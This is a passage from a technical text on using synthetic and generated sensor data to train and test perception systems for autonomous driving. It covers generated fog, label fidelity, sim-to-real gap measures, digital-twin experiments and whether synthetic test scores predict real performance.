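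Waymo claims that the model lets it explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet". According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, its examples include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded suburb and snow on a road lined with palm trees. The Decoder notes that the announcement came without benchmark results or independent evaluations. Such evidence matters because Waymo calls simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safety, which means using it for testing as well as training. Testing in simulation requires evidence that the car would react to a simulated elephant as it would to a real one.

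Engineers cannot check the generated elephant directly against fleet data, but they can use that data to test the method. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so engineers could pick a rare situation the fleet had encountered, withhold every recording of it from the model, generate it, and compare the results with the real sensor data.

The later *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative simulator for the same purpose, which produces each new frame in response to what the driving software does. Like Waymo, it argues that simulators that reconstruct recorded drives depend on what the recording captured. Unlike Waymo's announcement, the paper is a research publication, so other researchers can at least examine the method.

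### Searching an operating domain with prompts

Text-to-image models can also look for the cells in which a perception system fails. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, turned an operational design domain into a sentence with blanks:

{viewpoint} view of {size} {colour} minivan in front of {weather} {background}

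Filling the blanks in every possible way gives 18,720 cells. The researchers tested 1,230 of them, just enough for full three-way coverage. For each cell they generated 16 images with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and ran several image classifiers on them. They ranked the cells by the median score of the 16 images, so that a few badly drawn minivans would not determine a cell's rank.

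In the search, classifiers mistook a small orange minivan for a snowplough when it was shown from behind in front of a snowy forest. One classifier made this mistake on 300 of 1,000 generated images, but classified the minivan correctly when only one of the features had changed. The mistake probably occurs because snowploughs are often orange, often appear in snow, and carry the plough at the front, where a rear view hides it. The failure depends on three features at once, which supports testing combinations instead of single conditions.

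Metzen and colleagues then selected 16 real photographs that matched the description. The table shows how often two of the classifiers called the minivan a snowplough.

| Classifier | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

The generated images exposed a real weakness in VGG16 but missed one in ConvNeXt-B, which failed on six of the sixteen photographs. The sample is small, but a classifier with a true error rate of 1 per cent would almost never fail that often. A team can therefore use such a search to find failures and confirm each with a few real images, but should not treat a cell as safe because the search found none there.

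When the researchers planted known errors in a classifier, Stable Diffusion 1.5 helped them find the errors much more reliably than two newer versions did, apparently because its images followed the text more closely. Some cells are also hard to specify in a text prompt. "A pedestrian partly behind a parked car, 40 metres ahead" is easy to write as a scenario program, but a text-to-image model may put the pedestrian at the wrong distance.

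### Whether the labels still fit

Generated variants reuse the labels of the original scene, so the labels are correct only if the generator does not add or remove objects. A team can check this by running the generated images through a detector trained on real data. An unmatched label suggests the generator erased an object, and an unmatched detection suggests it added one.

If a detector finds a pedestrian at 60 metres in a clear video but not in the generated foggy version, either the generator left the person out or the fog hides them, as it should. Ning and colleagues therefore consider comparisons between clear and foggy videos unreliable. To train RealWeather to keep objects in place, they have it reproduce a video without changing the weather. A segmentation program then marks the lanes, pedestrians and vehicles in the original and the reproduction, and the reward is based on how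 much the two sets of marks overlap.

This training raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match, but the number of missing people can't be worked out from that average. If a distant pedestrian is 11 pixels tall and 4 pixels wide, moving the shape sideways by one pixel lowers the overlap to 33/55, or 0.6. The average would also be 0.6 if two pedestrians in five had vanished and the rest matched perfectly.

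Other checks miss some errors. The filter in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams checks the video without its labels, so its 3 per cent is the share of clips with visible defects, and a clip in which a labelled pedestrian never appears can look flawless. *WorldLens* (2026), which evaluates driving world models, crops out generated pedestrians and vehicles and averages a classifier's confidence in them. A badly deformed pedestrian lowers the score, but the average doesn't count people missing or added. Metzen and colleagues measured how often a generated car had the requested colour, background and body type, and found 89 per cent, with no cell below 85. A second model made that judgement and can also be wrong. None of these figures is the share of pedestrians that a generator erases or adds in fog, which a team needs to know.

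Annotators could estimate how often labelled pedestrians are missing from generated images by checking a sample of those who are close enough to be visible in the requested fog. If none of 300 are missing, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

Text prompts can also introduce labelling errors. In one example, Ren and colleagues kept the layout of an existing dashcam video and used the caption to request a snowy street with a moose crossing it. If that layout contains no animal, the moose has either replaced another labelled object or has no label. A team using a generator to put a deer on a foggy road would face the same problem if it relied on the caption alone. It is safer to add a box for the deer to the layout first, which is possible because the labels behind Cosmos-Drive include a class for animals.

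In training, an unlabelled pedestrian teaches the detector to treat a person as background, and a label on empty road teaches it to report people who are not there. In testing, if the generator has erased 5 per cent of the labelled pedestrians, a detector that finds every visible person scores a recall of only 95 per cent. If the generator draws pedestrians clearly when they should be faint, recall rises. These two errors can cancel, so a plausible score does not show that the labels are right.

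### What a generator can know about fog

Suppose a team has 40 real frames of fog at night, trains a generator on them and produces 40,000 more. The new frames are the result of a calculation on the old ones and some random numbers. Let X be the way night fog really looks, D the training data and S the synthetic data. A theorem known as the data processing inequality then gives

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D)

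where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If none of the 40 frames shows fog lit by a lorry's headlamps, the generator can only guess what that looks like, however many frames it produces.

Such frames can still be useful for training despite the theorem, because a detector trained directly on 40 frames would not learn everything they contain. A generator can also carry the look of fog from unlabelled recordings to labelled ones. RealWeather's bad-weather videos are spread evenly over rain, snow and fog, so it learned the look of fog from about 78 minutes of unlabelled video and can add it to any labelled clear drive. The simple filters in the lane experiment produced half of the gain without learning anything from foggy recordings.

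Generated images do not offer these benefits in testing. A score on generated fog measures how the detector copes with fog as it appears in the generative model's training data. If those data contain little fog, the score is a poor measure of how the detector performs in real fog.

Waymo says its generator was trained on much more than its own fleet has recorded. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulation models are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. The training data can therefore include fog, snow and elephants that other people filmed. Qian and colleagues' work on rain and snow gives this some support. When they prompted a general video model with text for heavy snow, it produced a light dusting, probably because its training videos were mostly clean and attractive. But when they drew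 simulated snowflakes into its input, the same model generated dense snowfall without further training. It had evidently learned what heavy snow looks like, although the text prompt did not elicit it.

The inequality still holds for the larger D, so the disagreement is about how much those videos show of what a particular car's sensors record in fog. They probably show a good deal of what its cameras record, although a phone and a car camera respond differently to a headlamp in fog. They show very little of what its lidar records, because ordinary video doesn't contain the false points that fog produces near the sensor. Waymo's model learned to produce lidar scans through additional training for the company's own sensors. It can plausibly generate the point cloud of an elephant, since that follows mostly from the animal's shape. But if the lidar recordings in that training include hardly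 any dense fog, internet video can't make up for their absence.

An experiment could show which side is right for a given cell. A team would remove all foggy recordings from its driving data and prepare two generators, one trained only on what remains and one with broad pretraining as well. It would then give both the same small number of real foggy frames, starting at zero and rising in steps. At each step it would train the same detector separately on each generator's output and, as a baseline, on fog computed from physical equations, then test each version on held-out real fog. If pretraining supplies knowledge of fog, the pretrained generator should beat the computed fog even when given no foggy frames, and extra frames should add little. Otherwise, the score should depend mainly on the number of real foggy frames.

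Ren and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because NVIDIA selected its 20,000 hours of driving partly by weather. Chowdhury and colleagues' forecasting study comes closer. The driving sequences used for training contained no light snow, yet the three-sensor model's lidar forecasts beat repetition in light snow too. This is only weak evidence for pretraining, because the training sequences included heavy snow and every forecast started from real frames of the same snowfall.

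A team can also test the generated fog directly, without training a model. At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 20 metres away should keep 55 per cent of its clear-air contrast, and one 60 metres away 17 per cent. The labels give the distances, so engineers can measure the contrast of several objects in a generated image and check whether a single fog density fits them all. If the generator has only added a uniform haze across the image, near and far objects will have kept the same share of their contrast.

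## The gap between synthetic and real sensor data, and its effect on training

A generated fog image can have the right contrast at every distance and still differ from a real one in pedestrian shape, camera noise or the size of the labelled boxes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" for all such differences and reserves "domain shift" for a difference between two data distributions. The domain gap, as defined earlier, also includes the effect on a model's performance.

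### Four parts of the gap

A labelled recording comes about in three steps. A scene c occurs, a sensor turns it into data x, and an annotator adds labels y. The probability of all three together is

P(c) × P(x | c) × P(y | x, c)

where the bar means "given". Synthetic data have their own version of each factor. The content gap is a difference in the first factor, and the label gap is a difference in the third. The middle factor covers both the appearance gap, which concerns how surfaces, light and air look, and the sensor gap, which concerns how the device records them. A pedestrian on a rural road in fog at night can illustrate each part.

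- Content: the simulated pedestrian walks on a pavement, but many rural roads have none, so real people walk on the carriageway.
- Appearance: the simulated fog is evenly grey, but real fog glows around every headlamp.
- Sensor: a real camera lengthens its exposure in the dark and blurs the pedestrian's legs, but the simulated legs stay sharp.
- Label: the engine draws a box around the whole body, but an annotator boxes only the part that is visible.

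The line between appearance and content is partly a matter of convention. Robotics 24/7's *NVIDIA Says Isaac Sim and Isaac Replicator Close the Simulation to Reality* reports NVIDIA's definition, which counts differences in object detail as appearance, though a crude deer model could equally count as a difference in content. The division is still useful because each part needs its own remedy; a better renderer, for example, does not add missing pedestrians.

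### Distances between datasets

The most common measure for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. A program then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features for the real images (r) and the synthetic ones (s):

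FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)², where σ is the standard deviation, so a synthetic set with the right mean but too little variation still scores worse than one that matches both.

FID is poorly suited to rare conditions. Its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 40 real frames of fog at night cannot determine them. FID also measures differences in scene content along with differences in appearance, so a set of foggy images from a different town scores badly even if its fog is perfectly realistic.

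*A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove content from the comparison between real and synthetic images. It uses the early layers of a network, which respond to edges and textures more than to objects. Each layer produces a set of maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the image. For every pair of maps, the method multiplies the two values at each position and adds up the products, which records which patterns occur together but not where. A second network, trained to place real datasets close together and each synthetic dataset apart from them, compresses these sums to 64 numbers. The resulting score, the Style Embedding Distribution Discrepancy (SEDD), has two versions. The first is the distance between the average real image and the average synthetic image in this 64-dimensional space, and the second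 compares the whole distributions. Lower values mean a smaller gap.

| Dataset | Type | SEDD, averages | SEDD, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | real | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes | real | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes | real | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| CARLA, translated to resemble Cityscapes | synthetic | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| CARLA, unprocessed | synthetic | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | synthetic | 0.275 | 0.406 |
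| Virtual KITTI | synthetic | 0.316 | 0.494 |

The score correctly places Virtual KITTI 2, which has better graphics, ahead of the original. But under both versions of the score, translated simulator images are closer to reality than the real photographs in nuScenes. This is probably because KITTI and Cityscapes were the real examples in training, so the score partly measures resemblance to those two datasets. Yao and colleagues removed night images from nuScenes and SHIFT, and name night scenes as a likely weakness. They did not check whether a lower score goes with better detection.

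Realism measures for lidar have similar problems. A 2026 competition scored the realism of synthetic lidar frames by pooling their points and comparing the points' positions with those in real frames. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, raised this score from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that real frames scored against other real frames. They divided the space into small cells and gave each cell as many points as real scans had there, with about 71 per cent of the points at random positions within their cells. The frames therefore scored almost as well as real ones without containing realistic cars, and Chen and Kuo conclude that such scores provide little information about individual objects.

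### The loss of a fixed detector

Another approach is to take a detector trained on real data and compare its scores on real and synthetic versions of the same scenes. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, did this with a digital twin (a virtual copy) of two urban districts in South Korea. They placed recorded drives in the twin, replaced each vehicle with a similar 3D model and rendered the result. A diffusion model, trained on pairs of renderings and real photographs, then made the renderings look photographic. The table gives the mAP of three detectors, in per cent, measured against the labels of the real recordings.

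| Detector | Real images | Renderings | Translated renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

Translation lowered the FID by 87 per cent, from 101.3 to 12.7, but recovered only 15 to 27 per cent of the lost detection score. Some of the remaining loss comes from geometry. The corners of the simulated vehicles were 0.57 metres out of place on average, and improving the appearance of the data cannot correct that.

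The drop in a fixed detector's performance on synthetic images is also a poor guide to their value for training. When Lim and colleagues trained FCOS3D on the renderings alone, it scored 6.9 on real images, compared with 33.9 after training on the translated versions and 37.6 after training on real images. Training on the renderings thus preserved less than a fifth of the performance, although a fixed detector tested on them kept nearly half. One plausible reason is that a detector trained on varied photographs can partly cope with a plain rendering, while a detector trained on renderings may depend on clean edges and uniform surfaces that photographs lack.

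### A bound on the error in real conditions

Learning theory offers a guarantee that links the two domains. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved it for two-way decisions, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a model h from some family of models, with error rate ε_S(h) on synthetic data and ε_T(h) on real data,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

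Two models in the family may disagree on a different share of synthetic images than of real images. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of the synthetic and real errors of the best joint model h*, the model in the family for which that sum is smallest.

The bound holds because h can be wrong on a real image only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on real images exceeds their rate on synthetic images by at most ½ d. On synthetic images, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

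Suppose a detector has an error of 4 per cent in synthetic fog, and some pair of models disagrees on 1 per cent of synthetic images and 31 per cent of real ones. Half of d is then at least 0.30, so the upper bound on the detector's error in real fog is at least 34 per cent plus λ.

A team can measure ε_S, but it needs real images to estimate d and labelled real images to estimate λ, so it can estimate neither in a cell with no real frames. Even with plenty of data, the bound is often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. If some pair of models disagrees on every synthetic image and on no real one, half of d is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent.

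Making synthetic images look real can reduce d, the distance between the synthetic and real image distributions, but it cannot resolve a conflict between their labels. If the engine labels pedestrians hidden by fog and annotators leave them out, no single model can match both sets of labels, so λ, the lowest combined error one model can reach on both domains, stays large however realistic the fog looks.

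### From game images to real streets

Early experiments found that game images can help train networks for real scenes but are a poor substitute for labelled real images. Richter and colleagues found that networks trained on their Grand Theft Auto V images plus a third of CamVid, a small set of labelled real street scenes, outperformed networks trained on all of CamVid. Tsai, Hung and colleagues reported in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) that a network trained only on the game images reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of about 37 per cent on Cityscapes, compared with 65 per cent for one trained on Cityscapes. Their method for adapting the network to unlabelled real images raised its mIoU to 42 per cent.

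*Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2017) seems to show the opposite. A car detector trained on up to 200,000 images from the same game did better on KITTI than an identical one trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images. But the real training set was much smaller than the synthetic one and came from a different dataset than the test images. Both results fit the view that synthetic data can work better than a small or mismatched real dataset, but works less well than real data from the place where the system will be used.

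The loss was larger for lidar. Detectors trained in CARLA reached an mAP of up to 87 per cent on CARLA scans but at most 19 per cent on KITTI, according to work by Dworak and colleagues cited in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023). *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes such losses partly to virtual worlds with too little variety and partly to simulators that ignore the reflectivity of materials and the angle at which the beam hits them. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes lidar models that include these properties.

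### Changing one factor at a time

The fall from 87 to 19 per cent combines all four parts of the gap. Huch and colleagues removed the content gap and measured the remaining loss. They took lidar recordings of autonomous race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas and replayed the same runs in a simulator, with every car at its recorded position. The simulated cars had 251 points on average and the real ones 219. Two detectors had around 14 per cent lower average precision on real scans when trained on simulated scans than when trained on real ones. Adding simple noise to the simulated sensor reduced the loss. Because the content was the same, this loss comes mostly from the sensor model. It would probably be larger on a public road, because a race track has one type of vehicle and little else.

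Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, studied appearance in more detail, using household objects instead of traffic. They photographed objects on a table, then rendered the same objects with matching cameras, lamps and room. A detector trained on the renderings scored an mAP of 81.9 per cent on the photographs, compared with 87.6 for one trained on real photographs. They attribute the difference to how precisely people had drawn the boxes, which makes it a label gap. They then introduced one fault at a time into the renderings and trained ten detectors on each version. The table gives average mAP, in per cent, on the matching photographs and on photographs of the same objects in other places.

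| Training images | Matching photographs | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| no fault | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| light reduced to 10 per cent | 81.1 | 66.4 |
| many holes in the 3D models | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| shadows from a different room fixed on the objects | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| very blurred textures | 71.0 | 44.9 |
| very uneven surfaces | 65.7 | 20.3 |

Uneven surfaces had the largest negative effect, while reducing the light had almost none. Darkness could still matter, because a renderer can dim an image without adding the noise and blur of a real camera at night. The order could also be different on a road, because the objects were at most 5 metres from the camera, and a pedestrian 11 pixels tall shows no surface detail.

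Holes in the models reduced performance by 2 points on the matching photographs but by 12 in other places (last column). The parts of the gap therefore do not simply add up, and a fault that seems harmless in a matched experiment can matter when the content also differs. An engineer who uses a digital twin to decide which faults to repair should repeat the test on recordings from other places.

### Correcting a lidar twin

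Chen and Kuo, by contrast, started with a flawed twin and corrected it. The competition allowed them to train detectors only on simulated lidar scans of two junctions, one in Hannover and one in Los Angeles, and tested the detectors on 50 real scans from each. They could use other real scans for validation and for statistics such as the typical length of a car.

The twins had no walking pedestrians. Their scans had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test scans, and in Hannover the whole virtual scene was more than a metre out of place. Even after the researchers matched the number of points per scan, simulated cars in Hannover were about 15 per cent shorter than real ones and had half as many points. The table shows the average precision (AP) before and after three corrections, or only the gain where that is all Chen and Kuo report.

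| Difference | Correction | AP on real scans |
|---|---|---|
| cars too small and too sparse | rebuilt them at real size and density | cars in Hannover, 0.56 to 0.63 (validation) |
| no groups of pedestrians | added simulated groups with people hiding each other | pedestrians in Los Angeles, +0.025 (test) |
| annotators labelled many cyclists as people, in bicycle-sized boxes | changed the detector's output to match | people in Hannover, 0.31 to 0.36 (validation) |

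The third correction made the detector agree better with the annotators without making it better at finding people. A team that ignored the label gap would have blamed the simulation for the errors this correction removed. No detector could have earned a full score, because 21 per cent of the labelled cars in one set of validation scans contained no lidar points.

The finished detectors reached an mAP of 0.205 in Hannover, which won that part of the competition, and 0.501 in Los Angeles. These scores are low, but the rules forbade training on real scans, so there is no detector trained on real scans to compare them with. Chen and Kuo also used test scores to confirm some choices during development, which makes the gains look slightly better than they would on new scans. Corrections of systematic differences typically kept a quarter to three quarters of their validation gain on the test scans,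 but changes fitted to a few vehicles did not. For example, an adjustment of truck lengths gained 0.096 in validation but lost 0.021 in the test.

### How many synthetic images replace a real one

Ratio studies vary the share of real images in the training set. *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022) reports how many real and synthetic images it takes to train a detector that matches one trained on 2,727 real images. The synthetic images in the table below come from Synscapes, the set rendered by tracing light. The last column gives the number of synthetic images used for each real image they replaced.

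| Share of real images | All images | Real images | Synthetic images per real image saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2,427 | 1,214 | 0.8 |
| 20 per cent | 5,685 | 1,137 | 2.9 |
| 10 per cent | 7,783 | 778 | 3.6 |
| 5 per cent | 18,166 | 908 | 9.5 |

Mixing synthetic and real images cuts the need for real ones by up to 70 per cent, but the number of synthetic images needed rises steeply as the real share falls. A mixture with 5 per cent real images needs more real images than one with 10 per cent, and more than twice as many synthetic ones. Some real data therefore seem irreplaceable, at least with this renderer. The results also depend on the type of object. *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) reports that a mixture with 10 per cent of the real images beat the full real set at detecting people. For cars, the mixture beat the same 10 per cent used alone.

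Lim and colleagues found a gentler decline when they replaced real frames with translated synthetic copies of the same scenes, keeping the total number fixed. FCOS3D's mAP was 37.6 with real images only, 36.1 with half of each and 33.9 with synthetic images only, or 90 per cent of the real-only score. But the synthetic copies reproduced labelled real drives, and the translator was trained on photographs of the same streets. The experiment therefore measures how much the change in appearance lowers mAP, and does not show that a team can do without recordings.

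Another experiment addresses that question more directly, because it includes 28,000 frames from simulated drives that nobody had recorded. The table gives mAP (%) on real images from the two target districts.

| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| real, target districts | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| real, elsewhere in South Korea | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| synthetic, new drives | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| synthetic, new drives and copies of real ones | 45.5 | 49.1 |
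| real from elsewhere, and both synthetic sets | 51.0 | 55.8 |

The new synthetic drives alone were clearly worse than real data from other places. The combination in the last row beat real data from the target districts, but it has about 99,000 frames and the target districts only 24,000. A fair comparison would need a detector trained on both real sets together, which the table doesn't include. The result is still encouraging for a company that already owns recordings from elsewhere and a digital twin of the new district.

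### Mixing, fine-tuning and the amount of real data

A team can mix synthetic and real images throughout training, or train on synthetic images first and then on real ones, which is called fine-tuning. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) compares the two with a fixed total of 3,510 images. Both approaches can beat training on one kind of data alone. Fine-tuning gave a large benefit, reaching an average precision of 83.7 per cent with equal numbers of synthetic and real images. In the camera studies that Huch and colleagues review, fine-tuning also did better than mixing, though it did not remove the gap. In the Clear2Fog experiments, however, fine-tuning helped only with an unusually high learning rate.

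Fine-tuning has an advantage because the last stage of training uses only real data, so the network's final adjustments suit the real sensor. For rare cells, this could be a drawback. If the real images contain no deer in night fog, nothing in the last stage rewards the network for detecting one, and it may lose what it learned from the synthetic frames. Mixing keeps the synthetic deer in every pass through the data. The studies above report scores for whole test sets or classes of object, so they do not show whether fine-tuning causes this loss. A team can check by testing its detector on the synthetic deer before and after fine-tuning.

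Gains from synthetic data tend to shrink as real data accumulate, as in the Cosmos-Drive-Dreams results for fog. Lim and colleagues gained only 1.0 point of mAP when they added synthetic copies to all their real images from the target districts. This is little concern for common conditions, which more recording will eventually cover. The gains may not shrink for an empty cell, a condition with no real examples, because ten times as many ordinary drives may still contain no deer in night fog.

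### Gains in rare conditions

Because an average hides what happens in a rare condition, it is also a bad measure of whether synthetic data helped there. If a condition makes up a share p of the test frames, the change in a score that averages over frames, such as pixel accuracy, is

Δ = p × Δ_rare + (1 − p) × Δ_common

If dense fog appears in 0.1 per cent of frames, a gain of 5 points in fog raises the average by 0.005 points. A loss of 0.1 points in clear weather would lower the average by about twenty times as much. A team that selects its training data by the average would therefore reject the fog images, even if the loss is negligible and the gain prevents collisions. The team has to report both the gain in fog and the loss in clear weather, and decide how much loss in common conditions it will accept.

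The evidence from real bad weather is positive but limited. Training with computed lidar fog and snow or with clips from Cosmos-Drive-Dreams improved results on real recordings, and training with the computed snow did not reduce performance in clear weather. Clear2Fog's images helped only modestly, and only when combined with real fog data.

The digital-twin results for driving add little here. Lim and colleagues used only daytime recordings, and the studies of race cars and the two junctions tested the simulation of objects and sensors, not of weather. The results do show trade-offs, though. For DETR3D, Lim and colleagues' best mixture beat training on the target districts by 3.7 points for vehicles 30 to 50 metres away, but scored 2.2 points lower for those within 15 metres. Chen and Kuo found that taking both two-wheeled classes from the detectors trained on rebuilt objects raised the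 score for bicycles by 0.058 but lowered it by 0.012 for people and 0.010 for motorcycles, so they took only the bicycles from those detectors.

A test set can also contain too few examples of a rare class to reliably measure how well a detector handles it. The Hannover test scans had 25 labelled buses and 27 motorcycles, and Chen and Kuo's detectors scored close to zero on both. In one set of validation scans, about half of the bus labels belonged to a single car-sized vehicle, so improving a detector's score on such a set mostly means fitting that vehicle. A team with only a few real frames of deer in night fog has the same problem. It may gain more by using those frames to check how realistic the simulated fog, lamps and deer are than by using them to choose between detectors.

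## Whether test results on synthetic data predict results on real data

Gains from training on synthetic data do not show that test scores on synthetic data predict scores on real data. Researchers have measured this predictive validity in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results.

### Four meanings of prediction

A synthetic test can predict real results in four ways.

- **Same average score:** a detector's recall or mAP is about the same on synthetic and real data.
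- **Same ranking:** the detector that does better on synthetic data also does better on real data.
- **Same failures:** on matched pairs of scenes, the detector misses the same objects.
- **Same reasons:** the detector relies on the same parts of the scene to reach its output.

If a team wants to show that a detector's recall exceeds a required value, the average score on synthetic data has to match the average score on real data. If it only has to choose between detectors, only the ranking has to match. For example, three detectors might have a recall of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in synthetic fog and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30 in real fog. The synthetic test ranks the detectors correctly but overstates the best one's recall by 0.30.

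Studying the cases a detector misses in synthetic images helps an engineer fix it only if it misses the same cases in real images. The table below gives made-up results for 100 pedestrians, each of whom appears in a real image and in a synthetic copy of that image.

| | Found in real image | Missed in real image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in synthetic image | 70 | 15 |
| Missed in synthetic image | 15 | 0 |

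The detector's recall is 85 per cent on both the synthetic and the real set, so the average synthetic score predicts the real one. But none of the 15 synthetic misses occurs in the real images. Perhaps the detector misses people in front of dark hedges in the synthetic images and people beside bright headlamps in the real ones. The engineer could then fix all 15 synthetic misses without fixing any of the real ones.

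The two results agree for 70 of the 100 pedestrians, fewer than the roughly 75 expected if the misses were unrelated (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). A team should therefore compare any agreement figure with the one that chance would produce.

The reasons a detector scores similarly on synthetic and real data matter most in conditions where a team has no real data to compare. A detector that finds synthetic pedestrians by their sharp outlines may have similar scores on both in clear weather but different scores in fog, because real fog blurs outlines more than simulated fog does. If the detector relies on the same cues in both kinds of data, the team has more reason to expect similar results in conditions that nobody has compared.

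### A robot in a scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well a simulator predicts the performance of robots that navigate by camera. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and scanned each arrangement to make a virtual copy. A small wheeled robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of given coordinates. Nine navigation models each made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the virtual copies. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

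Their measure is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

The ordinary correlation coefficient between simulated and real scores is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 when there is no such relationship. Adding 0.3 to every simulated score would not change it, so it measures agreement in ranking more than agreement in average score.

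With the simulator settings of a 2019 research competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success in the real room varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real one stopped. Models trained in the simulator had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts.

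Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding, each at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest without sliding or random error. The second row of the table uses a score that also rewards short paths.

| | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path-weighted success | 0.603 | 0.875 |
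| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Tuning also brought the average path-weighted score closer to the real-room score of 0.57, from 0.67 with the competition settings to 0.52 with the tuned ones.

However, the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the real results of these nine models in this room, then reported the correlation for the same models and room. The best of 22 results is usually partly due to luck, and they ran no new real tests to measure how much. With only nine models, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, before any allowance for the selection.

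The best setting for random movement error was zero, although real robots do not move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. Like the fitted lidar coefficient in the fog hall, a tuned setting can make up for a fault elsewhere in the simulator. Switching off sliding is easier to trust because real robots stop at walls, so much of the improvement is probably genuine. A proper check would tune the simulator on some models in one room and calculate the correlation for other models in another room.

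The 0.844 correlation also applies to navigation. The score combines what the robot saw with how it planned and moved, and the main fault involved collisions, which do not affect a detector that only labels images. A team could use the same method for perception by running a dozen detectors on real and synthetic versions of the same scenes. Calculating the correlation across scenes instead of models would also indicate how far synthetic tests can reduce the number of real ones.

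### Detectors on matched scenes

Lim and colleagues' scores for three detectors on the South Korean digital twin offer a small test of whether synthetic data ranks detectors in the same order as real data. On the real images, PETR beat DETR3D by 7 points of mAP. It led by 0.3 points on the plain renderings and trailed by 1.5 on the translated, more realistic ones. The added realism narrowed the gap between synthetic and real scores but put the two best detectors in the wrong order. Three detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a smaller gap in average score does not guarantee a more accurate ranking.

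Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, compared results object by object. They drove a one-sixth-scale car between small red and green cones in a laboratory while a tracking system recorded its position. They rebuilt the laboratory in a simulator and moved a virtual camera along the same path. For each cone, they measured how much the detector's box overlapped the labelled one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

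Comparing each real cone directly with its simulated copy would be too sensitive to small changes in camera position and angle. The overlap scores of individual cones changed noticeably between two simulated datasets that differed only by camera shifts of about a centimetre and a degree. The researchers therefore grouped cones whose surroundings had similar labels and used the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of real and simulated scores in each group. This distance is the average amount by which the scores would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A typical score was 0.8, so a distance of 0.08 would be about a tenth of the detector's performance.

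A detector trained on real images scored nearly the same on real and simulated cones, but an otherwise identical detector trained on simulated images scored very differently on the two sets. Both detectors were tested on the same images, so how well simulated test results predict real ones depends on the detector as well as the simulator.

A detector trained on a generator's images learns whatever is peculiar to them, so its score on test images from the same generator is a weaker predictor of its performance on real data. A team can generate its test data with a different simulator or fog model, but this helps only if the two do not share the same faults.

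The comparison also leaves out scenes that have no counterpart in the other dataset. When Elmquist and colleagues divided the laboratory data into sets of 100 images, only about half of the cones in a real set had a similar cone in a simulated set, compared with about 60 per cent between two sets of the same type. Between the real laboratory and a simulated hallway, fewer than 20 per cent of the green cones had a match. Cluttered views were the least likely to have a match, so the measured agreement mainly reflects the simpler views.

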